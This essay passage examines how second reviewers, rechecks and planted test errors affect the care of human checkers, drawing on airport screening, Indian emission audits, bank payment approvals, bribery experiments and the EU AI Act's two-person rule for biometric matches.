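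The firm spends much less per image if it gives each worker ten images, duplicates only some of them, and pays nothing if any answer differs from a colleague's. A worker who doesn't look risks the wage for all ten. Bohren and Kravitz's formula implies that the firm should duplicate about four images in five, and the cost falls to just under $0.10 per image. With jobs of 100 images, it should duplicate just over a quarter, and the cost falls below $0.03 per image.

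Having a second worker increases effort here because the firm uses the second answer to decide the first worker's pay. The workers check each other, and Bohren and Kravitz find that appointing some of them as specialised monitors would cost more.

They also argue that duplicates are cheaper than items with known answers. Suppose two workers judge ten images each. If the firm already knows the answers for two of each worker's images, it learns 16 new answers. If the workers instead have two images in common, it learns 18 for the same wages. But this comparison assumes that the known images are ordinary ones. If the firm chooses a known obscene image, a worker who approves everything without looking is certain to fail, but a duplicate of an ordinary image exposes that worker only one time in 20.

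The advantage of planted errors therefore grows as real errors become rarer. If only 1 per cent of images were obscene, the wage for a single duplicated image would be $2. Duplicates, like any scheme that pays for agreement, also fail if everybody approves every image without looking. A planted error still catches them, because the firm already knows the answer.

### Bombs that aren't there

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years. Their X-ray machines insert a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent of them. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button and learn at once whether it was a test. A message also appears if they miss the planted image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

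In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted images did better in the covert tests. An earlier study had found such a link in one set of data but not in another.

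This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people detect real threats. It doesn't show that planted errors make people more careful, because every screener in the study worked with them. Planted images may also help by making threats less rare, since people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

Judging one person takes many tests, because some planted images are much harder to find than others. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the person. By their formula, a reliability of 0.9 takes nearly 400 tests, which is about how many the screeners averaged in a year. If Ruth reads ten changes a day and one in 20 contains a planted error,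 she will need more than three years to complete that many tests. The company can still pay her for each planted error she finds, but it shouldn't dismiss her over one month's low score.

### Recognisable tests, escaped errors and trust

Screeners can sometimes spot a planted image because it looks artificial. For example, a bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 34 per cent of planted images had such flaws or showed an unrealistic situation.

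The effect on detection seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners searched 600 images, each with a planted threat. Items at an odd angle were easier to find, but the model fitted to the results implies that the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent without such items.

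Yin and colleagues work out how much less effort a reviewer puts into ordinary changes if she can partly recognise the tests. Suppose one change in 20 is a test, but Ruth thinks an ordinary change has only a 4 per cent chance of being one. Her effort on it falls from 0.8 to 0.04 × 16 = 0.64. If she can recognise every test before reading, she has no reason to read anything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people have already corrected, since these look exactly like the AI's other mistakes. The company would need to keep updating the collection, because a new model may make different mistakes.

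A planted error can also cause the harm the review was meant to prevent. At the airport, a screener who finds a planted image has to inspect the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat. The software company should likewise plant errors only in a copy that the reviewers see, and release the original whether or not anyone finds them. Where that is impossible, as with a drug already in a syringe, a simulation like the one Westbrook's team used to test nurses is safer.

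Secret tests may also make colleagues suspicious of one another. Rahman describes how New York's police placed honest officers in corrupt groups as informants. There were few informants, but a criminologist he quotes says "no one was quite certain who could be trusted to keep silence". That uncertainty is useful against corruption, but it would be harmful if it stopped Omar from asking Ruth about a line he didn't understand.

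A company can be open about running tests while keeping their timing secret. The airport's screeners, for example, knew that planted images measured their performance. Yin and colleagues call for transparent policies and fair wages. Ruth would also have more reason to trust the scheme if someone outside her management held the list of planted errors. Otherwise, a company that owes her a bonus could deny that a change was a test.

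### Rechecking the auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that testing checkers changes what they do comes from a trial that used surprise rechecks instead of planted errors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose the auditors themselves and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

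Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
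- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report this falsely. The difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so the new system didn't produce it by attracting more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

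Because the four changes were randomly assigned as a package, the trial provides strong evidence of their combined effect, but it can't isolate the effect of the rechecks. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on one another. Rechecks would give auditors only a weak incentive if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency. Other evidence from the trial suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but it doesn't come from a random comparison.

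The engineers who repeated the readings were second reviewers, but the auditors had little reason to free-ride on them because the regulator used the engineers' readings to judge the auditors. An auditor who guessed risked being caught and, in the second year, losing money.

Duflo and colleagues consider rechecks a good substitute for Rahman's secret manipulation because pollution varies unpredictably, and an auditor who hasn't measured it can't reliably guess what the engineers will find. If a company's AI is very accurate, a reviewer who hasn't checked its output can usually guess that it's correct, so the company would have to plant errors to make the right answer hard to guess.

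## Two or three approvals on a bank payment

The rechecks in Gujarat showed the regulator how accurate each auditor was. Banks use a simpler rule that doesn't measure each reviewer's accuracy. Under the four-eyes rule, one employee enters a payment and a second must approve it before the bank sends the money. A six-eyes rule adds a third person.

Supervisors have long expected banks to work this way. In 1997 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended that authorities check for the four-eyes principle before licensing a bank. In the United States, *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, part of a handbook for bank examiners, describes sending each wire to a second terminal, where an independent employee verifies that it is accurate and authorized. The bank should send it to the Federal Reserve only after this check. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal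 Controls*, from the supervisor of US credit unions, goes further by having different people request a payment, approve it and reconcile the accounts. A credit union with few staff may ask a board member to approve payments.

The rule is meant to stop both fraud and error, and free-riding weakens it against error long before it weakens it against a clerk stealing alone. Suppose a clerk could steal $10,000 with a false payment but would lose $200,000 in future earnings if the approver noticed. Even if the approver reads only one payment in 20, the clerk loses money on average by stealing. The same approver stops at most one honest mistake in 20, because the risk of being caught doesn't deter a clerk who doesn't know the amount is wrong.

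### Revlon's lenders

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. In August 2020 it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest. According to Midpage's *In re Citibank* (2022), a summary of the later appeal, it also wired them about $894 million of its own money, the whole outstanding principal. Most of that wasn't due for another three years.

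The trial judge explained in a 2021 opinion how the payment got past three people. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction in the bank's loan software, Flexcube, as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. They then had to divert the principal to an internal "wash account", which took three separate settings. A contractor in India, whose role was called "maker", changed only one of them.

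A second contractor, the "checker", reviewed the entry and also thought one setting was enough. The "approver", a Citibank manager in Delaware, received an email saying that the principal was going to the wash account, and replied that it looked good. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it gave no amount. The staff expected the interest to leave anyway, and each of them believed the team had diverted the principal correctly.

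Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and recovered about $385 million. The trial judge ruled that the remaining lenders could keep the money. That would have cost Citibank $500 million, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022.

All three people could have given the payment their full attention and still approved it, so free-riding isn't needed to explain the failure. They shared a blind spot that a fourth approver with the same training would probably have had too. The approver also knew from the email what to expect, much like in the primed checks on the children's ward. Free-riding may still have contributed, since an employee with sole responsibility might have felt more need to open the manual. But a screen showing the total about to leave the bank would have helped more than another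 approver, because even someone who had never heard of the three settings could have seen that the total was more than 100 times too large.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which relies on the Financial Times, reports that the error was missed by both a payments employee and a second official, who had to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day. The Financial Times also reported that the first employee had used a rarely needed back-up screen, where the amount box was pre-filled with 15 zeros that the employee had to delete.

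A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, according to Fortune (2025). The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

A shared misunderstanding of the software may explain why the first employee left the zeros in, but it doesn't easily explain why the second official approved the payment. The sum was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets, so anyone who registered the amount would have known it was wrong. The official may have approved the payment without reading it, or the screen may have made the amount hard to read.

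If the official didn't read it, the press reports don't establish why. The official may have trusted the first employee to have got it right, which would be free-riding or close to it, or may have trusted the computer. Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280* reports the bank's explanation that a transaction that large would not have gone through anyway. An approver who knows that has less reason to look out for absurd amounts. The third employee was looking at balances, so didn't depend on what the first two had seen or assumed.

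These events don't show whether second approvals work, because under a four-eyes rule every wrong payment that leaves the bank has passed two people, however good the approvers are. If clerks get 1,000 payments wrong in a year and the approvers stop 990, the other ten will still have passed two people. Lang (2025), in *Bank error in your favor*, mentions a report that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, but that count doesn't show how many mistakes the approvers stopped. To find out what a second approver adds, researchers need to compare similar decisions made with and without one.

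### Small-business loans in Switzerland

Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) made such a comparison in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, using 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks proposed for small businesses between 2006 and 2013. In 77 per cent of cases a credit officer had to approve the rating, and the loan officer could tell this in advance from the bank's rules.

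Ratings ran from 1, for the clients most likely to default, to 8. A computer model calculated a rating from the firm's financial record and the loan officer's answers to seven questions about its management and prospects. The loan officer could then override the result. Brown and colleagues measured how many notches each loan officer had added to the rating the model would have given if every answer had been "average".

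| Average change in the rating, in notches | Approval required | No approval required |
|---|---|---|
| By the loan officer | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| By the credit officer | −0.12 | – |
| Total | +0.16 | +0.06 |

After adjusting for differences between clients and between loan officers, Brown and colleagues estimated the gap in the first row at about 0.20 notches, or one extra notch for every five clients. The credit officers reversed only part of the inflation, so final ratings were still more generous, on average, where two people had to agree.

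The loan officers were inflating their requests rather than free-riding. Their pay and promotion depended partly on how much they lent, while credit officers had no such reason to favour lending, so a loan officer who expected a request to be cut could gain by asking for more. Credit officers reversed about one in six overrides but rarely corrected for generous answers to the seven questions, and loan officers with more experience of the system did more of their inflating through those answers.

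Brown and colleagues also found no sign that loan officers contributed less when somebody else had the final say. The officers answered "average" about as often, and left the model's rating alone about as often, whether or not somebody else made the final decision. This is mild evidence against free-riding by the first person, though a careless answer also counts as a contribution on these measures.

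At two of the banks, Brown and colleagues had data on which clients defaulted within a year. Among financially weak clients whose ratings needed no approval, those the loan officer had upgraded by one notch were 4 percentage points less likely to default, compared with an average default rate of 12.5 per cent. Loan officers' upgrades were about as informative when approval was required, despite the inflation. The credit officers' corrections, however, had no detectable relation to default. Only 161 of the 3,889 ratings in this part of the study were followed by a default, so the corrections may have had a modest value that was too small to detect.

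The banks differed in other ways besides their approval rules. Three required approval for at least 90 per cent of ratings and two for almost none. The only bank with many ratings of both kinds had a gap of just 0.09 notches, which could be due to chance, or 0.16 without adjusting for loan officers' experience. Brown and colleagues also cite a study of mortgages by Tobias Berg, which found that internal risk management did reduce credit risk. They point out that small-business loan officers have much more discretion than mortgage officers, and may have more information about their clients that isn't in the accounts.

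The Swiss result is therefore a warning about second approvals where the first person wants a "yes" and supplies much of the information. The software company could create the same problem by paying Ruth for the number of changes she released and asking her to give Omar a risk rating for each one.

### Is it harder to bribe two people?

A second approver who adds little information could still make corruption harder. If each of two officials would accept a bribe a quarter of the time, and they decided independently, both would accept about 6 per cent of the time.

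Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled if the official accepted. The official could refuse the money, accept it and do nothing, or accept it and spend 4 units to do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units and took 24 from the public, either out of other participants' earnings or out of a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

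In some groups, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute, and after that either of them could block the deal.

With one official, 25 per cent of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47 per cent succeeded when each official received the full bribe. When the two split the bribe, 42 per cent succeeded, still about two-thirds more than with one official, although bribers partly made up for the split by offering more.

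Schickora thinks pairs were better at seeing that keeping their side of the bargain would bring in more bribes in the long run. In a single round, an official earns most by taking the bribe and doing nothing, but a cheated briber may stop paying. The result therefore applies better to an employee who takes kickbacks for approving loans than to one who steals through a false payment and doesn't have to keep anybody's trust.

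Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found more corruption when groups made the decisions, among both bribers and the people they bribed. The 504 participants were students in China and Germany, and group members could talk to each other.

Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch got a more favourable result when they put the second person on the briber's side. Two people had to agree, without communicating, before they could pay a bribe. This reduced bribes when people played repeatedly but had no effect when they played once. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) suspected that communication explained why the studies disagreed.

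Horten's test was a student project at the University of Passau with 177 participants. A "firm" could offer a bribe to two officials, and the bribe succeeded only if both accepted. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first.

| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| An official accepts the bribe | 50% | 52% |
| Both accept | 25% | 41% |
| Both refuse | 25% | 38% |

Chatting hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it made the two much more likely to make the same choice. When they couldn't chat, both officials in a pair accepted exactly as often as two people deciding independently would. The four-eyes rule's protection depends on that independence. If two approvers always made the same choice, and each was as corruptible as before, the bank would be no safer with two than with one.

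This evidence is thin, because participants played for snacks and the harm to society was represented by the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper. Horten also treated the 178 bribes as separate observations, although the same people made decisions in up to five rounds, so the difference is less certain than the test suggests. Still, an experiment in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) had a similar result. The four-eyes rule significantly reduced corruption by making bribers less certain of success, but the benefit disappeared when the deal went through an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept.

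A bank could make such arrangements harder by having a computer pick the approver at random after the clerk has entered the payment, so that the two couldn't agree on a story in advance. An approver who found something odd could still call the clerk, but should also look at the customer's original instruction, since the clerk may be dishonest or, as at Citibank, mistaken.

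## Two people must confirm a face match: the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a rule similar to the four-eyes rule that banks apply to payments. Article 14(5) covers certain systems that identify people by their faces, voices or other bodily features. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, both must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Authority matters because a reviewer who isn't free to reject a match can't stop the organisation from acting on it.

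Since either person can stop a wrong match, each has a reason to leave the checking to the other, as Ruth and Omar do. The rule also makes it harder to act on correct matches. If each person wrongly rejects one correct match in ten, and they decide independently, the pair rejects 19 in 100.

### Which matches need two people

The rule applies to "remote biometric identification". This means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples on both sides of the line:

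| Use of AI | Remote biometric identification? |
|---|---|
| A stadium compares camera footage with a database after an incident | Yes |
| A broadcaster searches its archive for public figures | Yes |
| Police compare a photograph taken in custody with a database | No, because the suspect is actively involved |
| A camera at a stadium gate looks for banned fans, who must step in front of it to get in | No, for the same reason |
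| A border gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport | No, because it only confirms a claimed identity |

The rule's scope doesn't always match the harm a mistake could do. A false match with a custody photograph could link an innocent person to a crime, while a mistake in the broadcaster's archive might only mislabel a clip. The broadcaster may still avoid the rule, since the Act lets providers exempt some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 17* says lawmakers left out systems that confirm a claimed identity because they are likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights. That reason is convincing for unlocking a phone, but not for a stadium gate system that wrongly identifies a fan as a hooligan.

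The Act also lifts the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The wording suggests that a police force can't exempt itself just because it is short of staff. But these are also the fields in which a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty.

When an exempt police force searches recorded material, it still may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the AI system's output. The draft guidelines suggest, for example, checking whether the person was somewhere else. This could be more useful than a second look at the same two pictures, because an alibi doesn't depend on how alike two faces are.

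### The same wording, sixteen months later

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to Article 14. But the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rule's effective date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The lawmakers' reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

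If a shopping centre installs a face-matching system before December 2027, the two-person rule will apply to it only if the system's design later changes significantly. The manufacturer can also keep selling new units of the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

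The Commission's draft guidelines explain which systems count as high-risk. They don't specify how the two people should work, because they leave human oversight to further guidelines that the Commission was preparing in 2026.

### Does "separately" mean that the second person can't see the first verdict?

In Article 14(5), "separately" should at least mean that each person does their own check, so two people can't both sign for one person's work. It is less clear whether the second person may know what the first decided, which the article doesn't explicitly ban. On a strict reading, someone who has already seen a colleague's "yes" isn't verifying the match separately, while on a looser one it is enough that both people looked at the pictures.

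The Act's recitals, or introductory notes, help courts interpret it but don't create duties of their own. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) supports the looser reading. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. The requirement should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. A log with two entries would look the same whether the second person studied the faces carefully or confirmed the colleague's verdict without checking.

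An organisation can still choose the strict reading. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has entered theirs takes little effort, so it would hardly conflict with the recital's concern about delay.

Even if two reviewers can't see each other's verdicts, both know that the AI has proposed a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw an earlier decision about the pair, and their ratings moved towards it. The effect was about the same whether they believed that a person or a computer had made the decision. Seeing the decision didn't affect how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones, but it changed how much resemblance they needed to call two faces a match.

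This is deference rather than free-riding, and it can bias two people toward the same answer even if they have never spoken. Article 14 requires systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It has no similar provision about relying too much on a colleague.

### Are two people better at matching faces?

Experiments on face matching give the two-person rule some support, though they don't test its exact procedure. In *Crowd Effects in Unfamiliar Face Matching*, White, Burton and colleagues (2013) combined the answers of people who had judged pairs of faces on their own, and the combined answers were more accurate than a typical individual's. This is good evidence that separate judgements contain different information, so a second careful person can improve accuracy.

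In *Unfamiliar face matching*, Dowsett and Burton (2015) instead let two people work together. Pairs were more accurate than individuals in all four experiments, mostly because the pair reached the accuracy of its better member. On difficult tasks, pairs did better than either member alone. In two of the experiments, people with low initial scores also did better alone after working with a partner.

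Under a strict reading of "separately", the two people would lose some of that benefit, because they can't learn from each other if they never talk. An organisation could have both people record a verdict before discussing the cases they disagree on. But if the person who said "no" then changes their mind, it is debatable whether two people have confirmed the match separately.

The Act also combines the two answers differently from averaging, which lets one person's confidence outweigh another's slight doubt. Under Article 14(5), a "no" from either person blocks the match. This should prevent more wrong matches than averaging does, but also reject more correct ones. Lawmakers probably wanted this tradeoff, since Recital 73 gives the consequences of an incorrect match as the reason for the rule.

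The choice of the two people may matter more than how they work together. White, Dunn and colleagues (*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, 2015) tested people on lists of possible matches from face recognition software. With adult faces, participants were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used such software at work did no better than students, while specialist facial examiners scored about 20 percentage points higher. Job experience is therefore poor evidence of the "competence" that Article 14(5) requires, and an organisation should test people before relying on them.

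Some evidence also suggests that the second judge needn't be a person. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) found that one forensic examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. But the examiner and the algorithm judged the faces independently before the researchers combined their scores. A verifier who starts from the AI's proposed match is less independent.

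These experiments show what a second person can add when both are trying. None gave participants a reason to leave the work to a partner, as months of routine checks might, so the results don't show how hard two employees will try on the job.

### Names in the log

The Act creates one of the conditions for judging each person individually, because Article 12(3) requires the system to be able to log who took part in verifying the results. The system must also be able to record when somebody used it, which database it searched and which input led to a match. This minimum list doesn't include each person's verdict, the order of the verdicts or how long each person took, but an organisation could record those too.

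The reviewers' names in the logs make individual feedback possible, and such feedback reduced loafing in the Berlin monitoring experiments. But Articles 12 and 14 don't require anyone to use the names for feedback. Providers have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the names may be gone if someone discovers a wrong match a year later.

An organisation also needs to know which verdicts were wrong. It may find out about a wrongly confirmed match when the victim complains, but it will rarely hear about a correct match that a verifier rejected. If it judges verifiers only by complaints, they can protect themselves by rejecting every doubtful match. This is safer for the public than confirming everything, but the system could then find almost nobody.

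### Who pays for a wrong match

The person the AI misidentifies isn't part of the team but bears most of the harm from a wrong match. They may lose access to a place or be blamed for somebody else's crime. The partners in Holmström's model divide their own losses, whereas the two verifiers may lose nothing from a mistake, and Article 14(5) sets no penalty for them. The organisation can expect a penalty if it skips the procedure, but if two competent people separately confirm a wrong match, it has arguably done what the article requires. The victim may be able to claim compensation under other laws.

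If verifiers have nothing at stake, even one person working alone would have little reason to look closely, so free-riding isn't the main problem. Adding a second person then makes little difference either way. The rule sets how many people must check, but leaves it to the employer to give them a reason to do it well.

The employer may have little reason to want careful checks. A football club suffers if a violent fan gets back into the stadium, but it loses only one ticket buyer if it bans the wrong person. It might therefore prefer verifiers who readily confirm matches, much as polluting factories in Gujarat could prefer lenient auditors. Recital 73 allows it to choose both verifiers from its own staff.

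### One list of matches, three arrangements

Suppose the club's AI compares footage of a fight with a database of known fans and produces a long list of matches, only a few of them wrong. Lena and Karim must both confirm each match before the club bans anyone. The following predictions are inferences from the models and experiments in earlier sections, and nobody has tested them on such a list.

In the first arrangement, the club holds Lena and Karim jointly responsible, and Karim sees Lena's verdicts. The AI is usually right and Lena has already confirmed the match, so he has less reason to look closely. He may also dismiss a doubt because she didn't share it. Lena knows that Karim will check after her, so she may be less careful too. If she would have been careful working alone, the club could stop fewer wrong matches with two people than with one, but if she would have been careless anyway,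 adding Karim can only help.

In the second arrangement, neither Lena nor Karim sees the other's verdict, and the club records each verdict under the reviewer's name. Karim can no longer copy Lena, and the club can recheck any match they disagree on. But both can still confirm the whole list unread and be right about nearly every match. Recording their names would discourage this only if they expected the club to find the wrong matches and trace them back to whoever confirmed them.

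The third arrangement adds planted errors, which here are pairs of photographs of two different people who look alike. As with Ruth and Omar, this gives both reviewers a reason to study every match, however rarely the AI is wrong. The club has to remove the planted matches before it bans anyone, and should use photographs of people who have agreed to this use.

The club also needs to plant some correct matches. If it planted only false ones, Lena could pass every test by rejecting the whole list, since a verifier can't always point to an error as Ruth could.

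The third arrangement is the most likely to keep both people checking the faces, but it can't help when neither can tell two faces apart. In those cases, the club would do better to check something else, such as whether the fan had a ticket for that match.

The prediction changes when wrong matches are common. Suppose the club instead uses ceiling cameras to scan 50,000 visitors for ten banned fans, and the AI wrongly flags one innocent visitor in 5,000. It will raise about ten false alarms and at most ten correct ones. Because about half or more of the matches are wrong, Karim has good reason to look for himself even after Lena has confirmed a match, so the club has less need to plant errors.

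### Institutional distrust or false security

The best case for the rule draws on an old idea about government, that institutions should guard against incompetence and bad incentives among officials. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux argues that institutions should treat the people who oversee AI the same way democracies treat officials. One of his six principles is collective decision-making; others include justification, accountability and transparency. Article 14(5) fits this approach. A verifier who is prejudiced or has a grudge can't get someone banned or arrested without a second person's agreement, and the log shows who agreed. Even occasional refusals by the second verifier can deter abuse.

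Laux also warns that the AI Act offers little guidance on how to make oversight effective. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Green argues that requiring human oversight can therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable, and lets the agencies and companies responsible for them shift the blame to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit the evidence to public review.

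The argument concerns human oversight in general, but it also applies to the two-person rule. A second confirmation could make a doubtful match look certain to a judge, even if both verifiers relied on the AI. Requiring one could also lead a legislature to allow a system it would otherwise have refused. If the match turns out to be wrong, the two verifiers named in the log could be blamed for it.

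Whether Laux or Green is closer to the truth about an organisation depends on how well its verifiers perform, which is hard for a regulator to establish. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The football club would pass a checklist if it had two trained people and two names beside every match. In an experiment, testers would give Lena and Karim matches with known answers and count the wrong ones they both confirmed.

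The club's planted matches would supply much of that evidence during ordinary work, and they would also show how much Karim adds to what Lena finds alone. Even if he added nothing, the club would still need him, because Article 14(5) requires at least two people, however good the first one is.
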